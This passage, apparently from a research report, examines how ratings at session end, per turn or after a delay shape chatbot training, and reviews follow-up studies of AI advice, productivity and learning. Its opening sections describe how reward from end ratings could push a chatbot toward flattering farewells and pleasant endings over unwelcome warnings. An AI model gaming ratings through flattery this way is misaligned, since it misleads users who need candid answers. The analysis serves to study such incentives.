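If a developer rewards a model only for ratings at the end of a session, and users rate by peak and end, the reward for an improvement depends heavily on which turn it occurs in. In chat B, raising any or all of the first four turns from 3 to 4 leaves the average of peak and end at 4. Raising the last turn from 4 to 5 lifts that average to 5, because the last turn is then both the peak and the end. The mean would rise by 0.2 for each extra point, whichever turn it was on.

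The model could also add a turn. If chat A continues with a warm farewell that the user scores 4, its average of peak and end rises from 3 to 4, although the disappointing answer is still there. The mean rises only from 3.6 to about 3.7. Training could therefore favour compliments and cheerful summaries at the end of a chat and discourage useful endings that are less welcome. A shop's chatbot that closes with "I could not confirm that this set has 8K" might get a lower rating than one that closes by congratulating the shopper. A chatbot usually can't tell which message will be the last, so the safest way to get a high final rating is to be pleasant whenever the user might leave.

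This is the extreme case. The results from Alaybek and colleagues suggest that real end-of-session ratings also reflect the average turn, so a good farewell would rarely raise the rating this much.

Per-turn ratings remove the last turn's advantage, because the user has already scored the earlier ones. They also seem to disturb the experience very little. Kahneman and colleagues cite several experiments in which reporting feelings from moment to moment hardly affected the later overall rating. But those sessions were short, and one participant in the BITE study reported becoming more critical after repeated surveys about a chatbot.

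The way a developer combines the scores creates new incentives. If the reward is the sum of scores from 1 to 5, every additional turn adds at least one point, so the model can increase its reward by dragging out the chat. If the reward is the mean, pleasant filler offsets a bad answer. For example, a useless answer scored 2 followed by five friendly exchanges scored 4 has a mean of about 3.7.

Scoring each turn by itself can also penalise a question that improves later turns. Suppose a chatbot begins with a tedious clarifying question and its three turns score 2, 5 and 5. Another guesses what the user wants and scores 4, 3 and 3. The first chat has the higher total, 12 compared with 10, but a developer who rewards each turn separately would train the model to guess, because guessing scores higher on the first turn. The developer has to credit the question for its effect on the later turns.

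A score after each turn is still an immediate rating. If users like flattery when they read it, per-turn ratings reward flattery throughout the chat, not only at the end. The sum of these scores is not necessarily the right goal either. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin apply their summing rule only where someone has separately decided that the quality of the experience is what counts. The rule may suit a chat for entertainment, but a person who asks about a tax form mainly wants the form to be correct.

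### Whether memories should count for themselves

One defence of ratings based on memory is that people have to live and choose by their memories. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin themselves say that people can learn from experience to maximise only the utility they remember. In the colonoscopy trial, 45% of the patients who ranked the procedure as the worst item on a list of unpleasant experiences came back for another, compared with 64% of those who ranked it as the mildest. Wirtz and colleagues found that vacationers' remembered feelings predicted their wish to repeat the trip, while the feelings they had reported at the time did not. A user who dreads opening a chatbot because of how the last chat ended may miss out on help, even if most of that chat was fine.

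Memories can also be pleasant or painful in themselves. The summing rule can include this, because remembering is a later moment with its own utility. *Back to Bentham?* gives the example of a safari in Kenya and the slide shows and storytelling that follow it. A good ending therefore has real value if people return to the memory often, which few are likely to do with a routine chat about printer settings.

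The cold-water experiment shows why a choice made from memory does not settle which experience was better. Kahneman and colleagues regard the preference for the long trial as a mistake, because they do not believe that a student offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have refused it. They find it harder to answer the ethical question of which preference a doctor should respect, since few patients would agree to extra pain just to improve a memory, yet people who have experienced both versions generally prefer to repeat the longer one.

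A polite closing line from a chatbot takes a second to read and harms nobody, even if its only benefit is a nicer memory. But if the line replaces a warning, or makes the user forget that the main question is still open, the user is worse off later. Repeated use offers some protection because, as the design site UX Tigers points out, a product that annoys people every day creates a new bad memory every day, which good endings will not erase. This protects users only from faults they notice. A shopper who never checks a television's resolution has no bad memory to learn from.

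## How a delayed survey is built and who answers it

A company that wants later ratings has to send people a request, and the details of the request affect both the scores and who gives them.

### What triggers the request

The simplest trigger is a fixed delay. According to GitLab's *Customer Satisfaction*, the software company surveys customers 24 hours after it solves a support request or closes it for inactivity. GitLab sends another survey only if the request has also stayed solved all day, so customers whose problem returns within hours don't get that survey until a later fix lasts. A chat has no "solved" status, and its consequences may appear the same evening, as with a recipe, or a year later, as with an error in a tax form.

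An event can also set the timing of a survey. The dating app Hinge recommends people to each other, which can lead to dates. VentureBeat's *Hinge now wants to know how your date went* reports that the survey process begins when two users exchange phone numbers in the app. According to Hinge's *What is We Met*, the app asks a few days later whether the two went on a date and whether the other person is the type they would like to see again. If the answer is no, Hinge takes this into account in later recommendations. The browser extension BITE similarly waits for an email on the topic of an earlier chat.

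A survey triggered by an event misses people for whom the event never happens. If a chatbot talks a shopper out of buying a television, no order confirmation triggers the survey, so the advice never gets a later rating, even if it was excellent.

A third way to trigger the survey is to show it the next time someone opens the app. Hinge's survey partly works this way, because users see it only if they open the app. This method misses people who have given up on a chatbot. In *Living with AI Companions*, a survey of Character.AI users, about a quarter of the participants who returned to the study had stopped using chatbots. The researchers could still reach them because the study had recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

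Companies may also limit how often they ask. Purdue IT's *TDX Administration* describes a university support desk that sends its survey one day after closing a request, but surveys the same customer at most once every 90 days. This spares frequent users repeated surveys, but their requests count for less in the average.

### How long to wait

Contact Center Pipeline (2015), a trade magazine for call centres, describes a customer who is pleased with a friendly agent. If the agent entered the wrong information, the customer may not find out until days later or when the next bill arrives. A survey sent the next day would mostly measure the agent's friendliness.

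Hinge based its survey's delay on how long users usually take to meet. Elite Daily's *Hinge's Newest Feature Is Designed To Make Your Next First Date* reports that users met an average of four days after exchanging numbers, so the survey appears after four days. Because some users take longer, those who haven't met yet can report a date later.

The delay also affects how many people respond. Jung, Ryu and colleagues (2023), in *When to Ask Customers for Feedback*, summarise two field experiments with more than 300,000 customers of South Korean online marketplaces. In one, at a travel marketplace, they randomly assigned customers to get a review reminder 1, 5, 9 or 13 days after their trip or tour, and compared each group with customers who got no reminder.

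Early reminders made customers less likely to post reviews. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Seeking reviews from online buyers?* (2023) reports that 6.32% of customers who received a reminder the next day posted a review within a week, compared with 12% of those who received none. Reminders after five days also reduced reviews, those after nine days made no difference, and those after 13 days increased them. The researchers attribute the early drop to reactance, the urge to resist a request that feels like pressure. In the second experiment, at an online clothing store, later reminders also worked better, and early ones put off younger customers the most.

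Jung and colleagues advise sellers to delay review reminders for at least as long as customers take, on average, to write a review unprompted. This rule is hard to apply to chatbots, because hardly anyone sends a developer an unprompted rating a week after a chat. An early request also does less harm when the user wasn't going to volunteer a review. The timing of reminders had a negligible effect on the ratings themselves, although the researchers could compare only people who posted reviews.

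The day of the week may also matter. Science Says' *Don't ask for reviews on weekends* summarises a 2025 paper in which researchers emailed 11,667 users a reminder on either a Wednesday or a Saturday, and it advises sellers to avoid weekends. That advice is meant to get favourable reviews, so it may not suit a developer who wants accurate ratings. A developer comparing ratings after different delays is safer using 7 and 14 days than 3 and 9, because the weekday stays the same.

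### What people see again

A delayed survey can show people the original chat, a summary of it, or neither. If it shows neither, the ratings depend on memory, and people seem to remember their own use of chatbots poorly.

In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked 52 regular users of ChatGPT or Claude what they used the chatbot for. The participants then uploaded their chat histories, a total of 140,834 messages, to a tool that used a language model to sort their personal questions into eight roles. In four roles, the user treats the chatbot as an "oracle" that supplies a judgment, a decision or a finished text, for example by asking "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" In the other four, the user wants help with their own thinking, for example by asking what might make the criticism fair or unfair.

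Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named the role they most often gave the chatbot. Making decisions was the most common role in the logs, but participants ranked it fourth. They ranked laying out different perspectives second, although it was second to last in the logs.

The tool then showed participants charts of their use, with examples from their own prompts. In written comments, 35 expressed surprise. On a separate rating scale, 23 reported using AI more than they would like. When the researchers asked participants to name one change they would make, 19 said they would rely less on the chatbot as an oracle.

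The participants judged their habits, so the study doesn't show how they would have re-rated particular answers. It had no comparison group that saw no charts, so the researchers cannot tell how many participants already wanted to change, and they did not check whether anyone changed. The researchers avoided mentioning possible harms, but the charts labelled oracle use "Tell me what to think or do", which some participants may have read as criticism. A log lets people judge a pattern they could not see in any single chat, but their judgment depends partly on how the survey summarizes the log.

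Of the 52 participants, 51 accepted the analysis as accurate. Their agreement is weak evidence of its accuracy, because people often accept a wrong record of their own past.

### Rating afresh or revising the first score

Eggs and Jäckle (2015), in *Dependent Interviewing and Sub-Optimal Responding*, studied such a case. Because of a data error, interviewers for a German survey told some households that they had reported receiving unemployment benefit at the previous interview, when they had actually reported that it had ended. The interviewers then asked how long the benefit had continued. According to official records, 280 of these households were not receiving the benefit at the time of the previous interview, yet 64.3% of them did not contradict the interviewer. Households let the mistake stand more often when the benefit had ended recently. The share was 80.4% if it had ended one to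 three months before the previous interview, compared with 48.2% if it had ended at least 14 months before.

Showing users their first score may therefore anchor the second, pulling the new judgment towards the old figure. A user who sees "You gave this answer a 4" may leave it at 4 without much thought. It is uncertain whether opinions are as easy to anchor as facts about benefits, since Eggs and Jäckle did not test opinions.

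Reminders can also help, because people who answer the same question twice often give different answers even though nothing has changed. Jaeckle and Eckman (2019) note in *Is that still the same?* that a reminder of the earlier answer reduces these false changes. If a user changes a rating from 4 to 3 only because they were less careful the second time, showing them the 4 would probably prevent the error.

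Hiding the first score does not fully remove its influence, because some people remember it. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023), in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, cite an earlier experiment in which about 70% of respondents correctly repeated an answer after nine minutes and about 40% did so after two weeks. Many may have repeated it because they still held the same opinion, not because they remembered it. In their own study, about 3,800 people tried to repeat answers on an 11-point scale after four months. They succeeded 34% of the time when they claimed to remember the answer and 27% of the time when they did not. The gap of seven percentage points is a rough estimate of what memory adds. People were more likely to remember extreme answers about beliefs and attitudes, so a first rating of 5 may influence the second rating more than a 3 would.

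A developer can get the advantages of both methods by asking for a new rating first, then showing the old one and asking the rater to explain any difference. Seeing the old rating then can't affect the new one, and the explanation helps to distinguish a change of opinion from a mistake.

### When the first question changes what follows

A first request can also change what people do. A user asked how much they trust a chatbot's advice about a rash may decide to call a doctor, and their later rating will then also reflect the doctor's advice.

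Companies have seen such effects in their customers. *The Scope and Persistence of Mere-Measurement Effects* (Dholakia and Morwitz, 2002) reports a field experiment in financial services in which measuring satisfaction changed what customers bought and how likely they were to leave. The effects grew for months and were still present a year later. The wording of a survey can also matter. *Mere Measurement Plus* describes an experiment with a national chain in which some customers took a survey that began by asking what had gone well. A year later, they had spent 8.25% more than customers who had taken a different survey.

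*The Impact of Survey Participation on Subsequent Customer Behavior* reports that taking part in a survey changed customers' purchases at an American car service firm, although some of the difference may reflect which customers chose to reply. If a survey changes when people come back, it also changes who sees the next survey shown to returning customers.

Health research suggests a smaller effect. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 randomised trials with about 104,000 participants and found that questions changed behaviour by an average of 0.06 standard deviations, which is very little. In the six trials with plans published in advance, the effect was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero. The paper also found signs that trials without an effect were less likely to be published. A rating request probably has little or no effect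 on most users' behaviour, but it could matter more for someone still deciding whether to follow the advice.

A developer can measure how the first request affects later ratings by asking a randomly chosen group of users only later. Suppose users who get both requests give an average of 4.2 after the chat and 3.9 a week later, while users who get only the later request give 3.5. Because the groups were random, the first request raised the later average by about 0.4, through anchoring, changed behaviour or both. Without the group asked only later, the developer would conclude that opinions had fallen by 0.3, when they would have fallen by about 0.7 if nobody had been asked early.

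This comparison must include the later ratings of users who ignored the first request. Otherwise the developer compares people who like answering surveys with a group that also includes people who don't. To learn how much of the 0.4 comes from changed behaviour, the developer also needs to know what each group did during the week.

Medical researchers use an extended version called the Solomon four-group design. As *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* explains, they randomly assign people to a treatment or control group and, separately, to an initial measurement or none. A developer could likewise vary which of two answers a user sees and whether the user gets an early request. An early request that raises the later ratings of both answers equally doesn't bias the comparison between them. The design would show whether the request changes one answer's ratings more than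 the other's.

### When disappointed users stay silent

Suppose a developer sends a flattering answer to 1,000 users and a candid answer to another 1,000, then asks for ratings a month later. Users give 4.5 if things turned out well and 2.0 if they turned out badly. Things turn out well for half the users who got the flattering answer, so its true mean rating is 0.5 × 4.5 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 3.25. They turn out well for 70% of those who got the candid answer, so its true mean is 0.7 × 4.5 + 0.3 × 2.0 = 3.75.

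Now suppose that only 2% of the users whom the flattering answer let down reply, because they may feel foolish or have left the service, while 20% of other users reply.

| Answer and outcome | Users | Response rate | Replies | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering, good | 500 | 20% | 100 | 4.5 |
| Flattering, bad | 500 | 2% | 10 | 2.0 |
| Candid, good | 700 | 20% | 140 | 4.5 |
| Candid, bad | 300 | 20% | 60 | 2.0 |

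The average rating among replies about the flattering answer is (100 × 4.5 + 10 × 2.0) / 110, or about 4.27. The candid answer gets 3.75, its true mean, because its satisfied and disappointed users reply at the same rate. The survey therefore ranks the worse answer first, and surveying more users would not correct the ranking.

The developer can correct the error by weighting each reply by the inverse of its response rate. A reply from a satisfied user counts 1/0.20 = 5 times, and a reply from a user whom the flattering answer let down counts 1/0.02 = 50 times. The weighted mean is

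(100 × 5 × 4.5 + 10 × 50 × 2.0) / (100 × 5 + 10 × 50) = 3,250 / 1,000 = 3.25.

To use these weights, the developer has to know the response rate among disappointed users. That requires knowing how many users were disappointed, which the survey was supposed to measure. The developer sees only that 110 of 1,000 users replied. The same replies could have come from about 909 satisfied and 91 disappointed users if both groups replied at a rate of 11%, and then 4.27 would be the true mean. Some users who didn't reply may also not know the outcome yet, which statistical models for late labels can account for.

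Even with the right rates, the corrected figure is unstable because ten people represent 500. The weighted mean would be about 3.47 if seven disappointed users happened to reply instead of ten, and about 3.09 if thirteen did.

Companies do use such weights. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks randomly chosen viewers how well a video they have just watched matches their interests. Meta weights the replies to correct for sampling and non-response. It sets how often the survey appears, but it can only estimate who ignores the survey and why. These ratings are immediate and take little effort to give, yet Meta calls the feedback "extremely sparse".

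A developer can estimate response rates from facts it has about everyone, such as how often they used the chatbot. This works if people with the same recorded facts are equally likely to reply whatever their outcome. In the example, it fails if disappointed users had the same recorded facts as satisfied ones before the advice went wrong. The developer can also pick a random sample of the users who didn't reply and try much harder to reach them, for instance by offering payment.

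### Who returned after a year

In the Character.AI panel in *Living with AI Companions*, 439 of 1,182 people returned for a payment of $10. About 60% of the original participants, or roughly 700 people, were no longer active on Prolific, so the researchers could not contact them. Nearly everyone who was still active seems to have answered, so refusal accounts for little of the dropout.

The people who returned still differed from those who did not. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of tasks a participant had completed on Prolific roughly doubled the odds of returning. The same increase in the intensity of chatbot use lowered the odds by about 37%, and in well-being by about 27%. A plain average of the second survey would therefore give too little weight to heavy users and to people who had been doing well.

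The researchers used a Heckman correction, which uses the first survey to estimate each person's chance of returning and adjusts the later results accordingly. They acknowledge that it cannot remove bias from factors they did not observe. For example, if a chatbot harmed someone during the year and that person left Prolific as a result, the first survey would not have recorded the harm.

### Consent to linking a chat with later events

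A trigger that captures consequences well usually requires access to more of a person's life. Hinge has to detect that two people have exchanged numbers, presumably by checking their messages automatically, and BITE looks at users' emails. Hinge promises never to show feedback about a date to current or future matches, and to use it only to improve recommendations and keep members safe. The other person on the date has little control over what the feedback contains. The same is true of a partner or manager whom a user discusses with a chatbot.

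Asking for permission is another source of selection. The German survey that Eggs and Jäckle used could link answers to official records only with people's informed consent, and 81% of those interviewed had given it at some point. In the study of Character.AI users, the researchers invited only participants who had agreed to further contact to take the second survey, and asked for their consent again before it.

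Cheng and colleagues used a design that reveals less. Their tool labelled the messages, and participants sent the researchers a file that contained the labels but no conversations. This protects privacy, but the researchers can't check a doubtful label against the text. Participants also had to request their data from the chatbot company and come back at least a day later to upload it. Of 932 people who began the first questionnaire, 139 qualified and 52 finished.

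It is probably best to ask for consent before the outcome is known. Someone who has lost money by following a chatbot's advice may not want the developer to link the loss to the advice, so refusals would depend on how the advice turned out. Early consent reduces this problem but does not remove it, because people must still be able to withdraw later.

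## What follow-up studies of AI answers have found

BITE, the browser extension that prompts people to rate a chat again when a related email arrives, offers one of the few direct comparisons of early and late ratings of everyday AI answers. Larger studies have followed people after they used AI, or after they stopped, and measured results such as well-being, working speed and exam grades. Some also asked people what they thought AI had done for them, so these later opinions can be compared with the measured results.

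### Eight people rate their chats twice

Gebreegziabher and colleagues recruited eight regular chatbot users, five of them students, through social media. For two weeks, BITE ran in their browsers while they used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as usual. It prompted them to rate chats about any of nine everyday topics, including homework, on 5-point scales for qualities such as trust and clarity.

BITE judged whether an email was related to a chat by dividing the number of different words the two texts shared by the number that appeared in either one. It asked for another rating if the result was above 0.5. This rule misses many relevant emails. A booking confirmation with 100 different words could never trigger a follow-up to a chat with 300, because even if the chat contained every word of the email, the result would be only 100/300, or about 0.33. The chats that people re-rated were therefore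 probably not typical.

BITE captured 182 chats, and people rated 71 of them twice, an average of 44 hours apart. The table shows how often the two ratings differed.

| Quality | Lowered | Raised | Changed in total | Asymmetry index | Mean change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 32 | 8 | 40 | −0.60 | −0.38 | .045 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 | −1.00 | −0.75 | .068 |
| Harmfulness | 0 | 15 | 15 | +1.00 | +0.21 | .083 |
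| Relevance | 36 | 18 | 54 | −0.33 | −0.32 | above .1 |
| Accuracy | 20 | 3 | 23 | −0.74 | −0.28 | above .1 |

The asymmetry index is the number of increases minus the number of decreases, divided by the total number of changes. For trust, it is (8 − 32) / 40 = −0.60. An index of 0 means increases and decreases were equally common, and −1 means every changed rating went down. The index leaves out ratings that stayed the same. Accuracy, for example, has an index further from 0 than trust does, but its rating did not change for 48 of the 71 chats.

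Ratings of all five qualities worsened, including harmfulness, for which a higher rating is worse. Only the change in trust was significant at the usual threshold of p < .05, meaning that a shift this large would occur less than 5% of the time if ratings had not changed systematically. But with five independent tests, the probability that at least one would be significant by chance is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

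Judging by the p-values, some of these changes also seem to have come from very few people. All 29 changes in clarity were decreases, yet the reported p-value is .068. If the changes were independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of all 29 going in the same direction would be about 1 in 268 million. The researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which in its common approximate form gives .068 for just four differences in the same direction. They may have averaged each person's ratings before testing them, in which case only four of the eight people lowered their clarity ratings on average.

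The scale itself could explain part of the decline. An answer rated 5 for clarity can only stay there or fall, so if most first ratings were high, careless re-rating would lower the average even if nobody had changed their mind. Similarly, if most answers started with the lowest possible harmfulness rating, careless re-rating would raise that average. The study had no comparison group that re-rated its chats after 44 hours without any related email, so it is unclear how much ratings would have fallen anyway.

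In interviews, participants gave reasons that could not be seen in the ratings alone. One had followed a chatbot's recipe, found parts of it confusing, turned to YouTube for help and ended up with a smaller meal than expected. This chat was not among those rated in BITE, but it shows why even clarity may be hard to judge immediately, since instructions can seem clear until someone tries to follow them. Another participant discussed a school project with a chatbot, then read several research papers and raised the ratings for relevance and accuracy.

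Homework made up 69% of the captured use, followed by shopping at 9.6%. An email two days later may remind students of a homework chat, but it seldom shows whether they have learned the material. The study did not measure how tasks turned out, so it cannot separate better judgment from hindsight bias. BITE supports the conclusions that people revise their ratings and that trust fell more often than it rose among these eight users. The size and cause of the changes remain uncertain.

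### Personal advice two to three weeks later

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a trial with far more participants and a randomly assigned control group. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a broadly representative sample of 2,302 UK residents in July 2025. Most of them spent 20 minutes talking with GPT-4o about a health, work or relationship problem of their own. The control group, about a ninth of the sample, talked with the same model about a hobby or interest.

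The researchers divided the advice group into eight and gave the model different instructions for each. Some instructions stressed safety, some asked for concrete steps, and some included personal details about the participant. A separate model screened every reply and replaced any that looked harmful. Reviewers later judged that 0.09% of the replies contained potentially harmful advice.

Participants answered questionnaires about things such as mood, anxiety and sleep before the chat, right after it, and two to three weeks later. The researchers combined the answers into one well-being score. About 95% of participants returned for the last session, which paid a higher hourly rate, and dropout rates did not differ detectably between groups. Disappointed users failing to respond is therefore a much smaller concern here than in an ordinary customer survey.

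At the last session, 75.6% of the advice group said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. The control figure is high because GPT-4o also gave that group plenty of advice about hobbies. People in the advice group were about as likely to follow suggestions with serious consequences as trivial ones. These figures are self-reported, and participants may have said they followed advice because they thought the researchers expected it.

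Right after the chat, participants had also rated the advice for qualities such as concreteness, safety and personal value. These ratings did not reliably predict who followed the advice once the researchers controlled for how strongly people intended to follow it. Intention did predict who followed the advice, as did finding it surprising. A developer who wants to know early whether people will use an answer may therefore learn more by asking them whether they plan to use it than by asking how good it is.

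Advice on personal problems lowered well-being for a while compared with a chat about hobbies, but left no lasting difference. Right after the chat, the advice group's change in well-being on the combined score was 0.09 lower than the control group's (plausible range 0.15 to 0.03 lower). At the last session, the difference was 0.02 (plausible range 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher).

An immediate rating can therefore be too low as well as too high. Talking about debts or a failing relationship can be unpleasant even if the conversation is useful. A developer who judged these chats only by how people felt at the end would have rated hobby talk above personal advice, although the two groups were indistinguishable a few weeks later. Part of the early gap arose because chatting about hobbies gave the control group a temporary lift.

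The later measurement also did not show that the advice had helped. Every group had a chatbot conversation, so the trial does not show whether either kind of chat was better than none. About 6% to 8% of people in each condition showed a clinically meaningful worsening on short screening tests for depression or anxiety, with no clear difference between conditions. The trial covered one short conversation in a general sample, so it provides little evidence about months of use or about people in a crisis.

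The trial also included a delayed rating. At the last session, the researchers asked, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" People who reported following the advice answered about one point higher on a 5-point scale than those who did not. The gap was nearly the same in the advice group (1.00 points) and the hobby group (0.98 points), so it does not show any special benefit from advice on personal problems. A company that surveyed only users with personal problems would lack this comparison and might take the gap as proof that its advice works.

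Right after the chat, before anyone had time to act on the advice, well-being scores had already improved slightly more among people who later followed it than among the others. The difference was 0.05 then and 0.11 at the last session. Some of the later difference may therefore come from the kind of person who follows advice, such as someone already motivated to change.

Another experiment shows how much an immediate result depends on the comparison. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025), 334 people talked with a chatbot about assigned topics and 193 others wrote about the same topics in a journal. People reported being happier right after talking with the chatbot than after journaling, especially when the topic was unpleasant, such as guilt or depression. Yet in the UK trial, people who discussed their problems with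 a chatbot felt worse than those who discussed their hobbies. The two results are compatible because writing alone about guilt is gloomier than chatting about a hobby. Heffner and colleagues measured happiness only right after the activity, so the chatbot's advantage may have faded as quickly as the gap in the UK trial did.

### Developers who thought they had worked faster

Delaying a rating makes it more accurate only if the rater learns something relevant in the meantime. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, ratings of one chatbot fell within minutes because participants learned whether the product met their requirement. Many people who use AI never find out so clearly whether its answer was good, which may be why Claude users who had adopted false beliefs still gave a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

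METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared people's beliefs about AI with a measured effect. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report on 16 developers who did 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, on software projects they knew well. Before each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether the developer could use AI, and the developer recorded the time spent.

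After the study, the developers estimated how much AI had changed their working time. The last column below applies each figure to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Change in time with AI | Time for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured effect | +19% | 119 minutes |

The forecast was 43 percentage points away from the measured effect. After many hours of work with the tools, the developers' estimate was only four points closer. The measured effect comes from hours they recorded themselves, so they had not simply lost track of time. Their forecasts also distinguished long tasks from short ones well, with a correlation between forecast and actual time of 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it.

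The developers could not see how long the same task would have taken under the other condition. Each completed about 15 tasks of varying difficulty, some with AI and some without. A 19% difference in time is easy to miss across such varied tasks, although a researcher can detect it by combining all 246 tasks and adjusting for difficulty. A user who asks a chatbot to draft a report faces the same problem, because the user never writes that report without help.

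The work may also have felt quicker. Screen recordings showed that developers with access to AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, checking the output, and waiting or sitting idle. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made it seem faster, but Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that a preference for easier work explained the slowdown.

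The measured slowdown applies to experienced developers working on large, mature projects with the AI tools of early 2025. Its plausible range was wide, from 2% to 39% more time. METR (2026) began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025, and its results suggest a speedup instead. For ten developers from the original study, tasks with AI took 18% less time, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new developers, tasks with AI took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

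These later figures are probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants did not submit some tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore missed people and tasks that AI may have helped most. METR thinks it likely that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

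A developer who kept believing in a 20% saving might therefore be about right today, without having learned anything from the earlier mistake. The original trial's finding of a mismatch between belief and measurement still holds. In a note on how it presents its research, METR (2025) wrote that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a much more robust takeaway than the slowdown itself.

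A longer delay may not make ratings more accurate either. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders. Looking back about a year, the median respondent thought that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, while the original trial was under way. METR asked different people about value instead of speed, so this result does not directly contradict the trial. But nobody measured what these respondents had actually gained, so the year's delay is no reason to trust the figure more.

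METR's staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. They were more likely to know about the gap found earlier between believed and measured gains, and METR weakly favours the explanation that this made their estimates more realistic. Alternatively, they may have overcorrected, or AI may be less useful for their work. If METR's preferred explanation is right, reading about measured results changed people's estimates more than the passing of time did.

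### Better practice and worse exams

A school exam can provide evidence of learning that a later opinion of an AI tool can't. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school students. According to The Hechinger Report, teachers first reviewed a mathematics lesson, and the students then practised the material in 90-minute sessions. The researchers randomly assigned classrooms to practise without AI, with a tool that worked like ordinary ChatGPT ("GPT Base"), or with a version designed to protect learning ("GPT Tutor"). All the students then took a test without AI. The researchers repeated this for four topics.

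| | Practice grades compared with no AI | Later exam grades compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No detectable difference |

According to Bastani and colleagues, students tried to use GPT Base as a "crutch" during practice. A student who gets a solution from the chatbot can hand in correct work without learning how to do it. Anyone judging the tools by practice grades would have concluded that GPT Base was better than practising alone, but students who had practised alone did better on the exam. The practice grades also didn't indicate which tool would do harm, since both tools raised them.

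The students were poor judges of this effect. According to The Hechinger Report, in surveys accompanying the experiment, they did not think ChatGPT had caused them to learn less. They could not have discovered the effect from their exam grades alone. Suppose students without AI average 60 points and those with GPT Base average 50. A student who gets 50 may be disappointed but blame a hard exam or a bad day. Attributing the ten-point difference to GPT Base requires comparing the randomly assigned classrooms.

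The researchers exposed the harm mainly by taking the AI away and checking what students could do alone. Delay played a smaller part, because the test followed soon after the practice. A homework survey like BITE's could be given much later and still miss the problem if students kept using AI for every assignment.

The effect may grow with longer use. TechBriefly (2026) summarises a study that tracked 26,811 secondary students in China for 30 months. Students who adopted AI spent about 30% less time on homework and got 18% higher homework scores, but their monthly exam scores fell by about 20% within six months. Over two years, scores on high-stakes entrance exams fell by 18% to 24%. About 80% of the losses came from students who finished assignments unusually fast, whom Fortune (2026) describes as having "outsourced" their homework to AI.

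These figures show an association with AI use, so they are weaker evidence of cause than a randomised experiment. For example, students may have turned to AI because they were already losing interest in school. If AI did cause the losses, a student could have been pleased with every homework answer for months before a poor exam result first showed a problem.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

The harm in the experiment by Bastani and colleagues concerned the subject that students had asked about, but other effects of AI have no obvious connection with any answer. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, randomly assigning 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked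 participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages, including those sent from other devices.

These people used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, although about 80% had used AI for social purposes at some point. Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84.4% of them, and only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected were relationships or personal reflection. Even so, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. This effect was small. It would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile if loneliness scores follow a bell curve.

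The 14-day group also reported more frequent in-person contact and more social support. The difference in daily social contacts widened over the two weeks. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or discussing ideas with colleagues when they would normally have asked a chatbot. However, only 7.7% of written answers explicitly mentioned turning to people for help or contact that the participant would otherwise have sought from AI, and 42.3% described little or no change in the participant's social life. Time spent working did not differ detectably between the groups.

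Two weeks after participants were free to use AI again, the researchers questioned 442 of them. The 14-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. It is unclear whether the effect had grown, because fewer people answered and the researchers used a different statistical method. By then, the 14-day group also felt more competent and more in control of their own choices, although neither difference had been clear at the end of the 14 days.

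Giving up AI had no detectable effect on mood or general well-being, either during the two weeks or afterwards, although other measures changed. A survey covering only how participants felt might therefore have found no effect.

The experiment has several weaknesses. Participants knew how long they had to abstain, and those in the 14-day group could earn a bonus of $80, compared with $5.71 for the others, which may have affected their answers. All had said beforehand that they would give up AI for $40 a week, so the people who depend on it most may be missing. By the end of the two weeks, 14% of the 14-day group and 26% of the one-day group had dropped out. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they weighted the data to correct for this, but weighting cannot correct for differences they did not record.

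Participants' reports of their own behaviour may also have been inaccurate. At the follow-up, the 14-day group reported spending much less time on AI than the one-day group, but usage records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference between the groups in messages, sessions or time. The records covered only ChatGPT and came from fewer people, so they do not prove the reports wrong. They are still a reason to be cautious about the loneliness scores, which were also self-reported.

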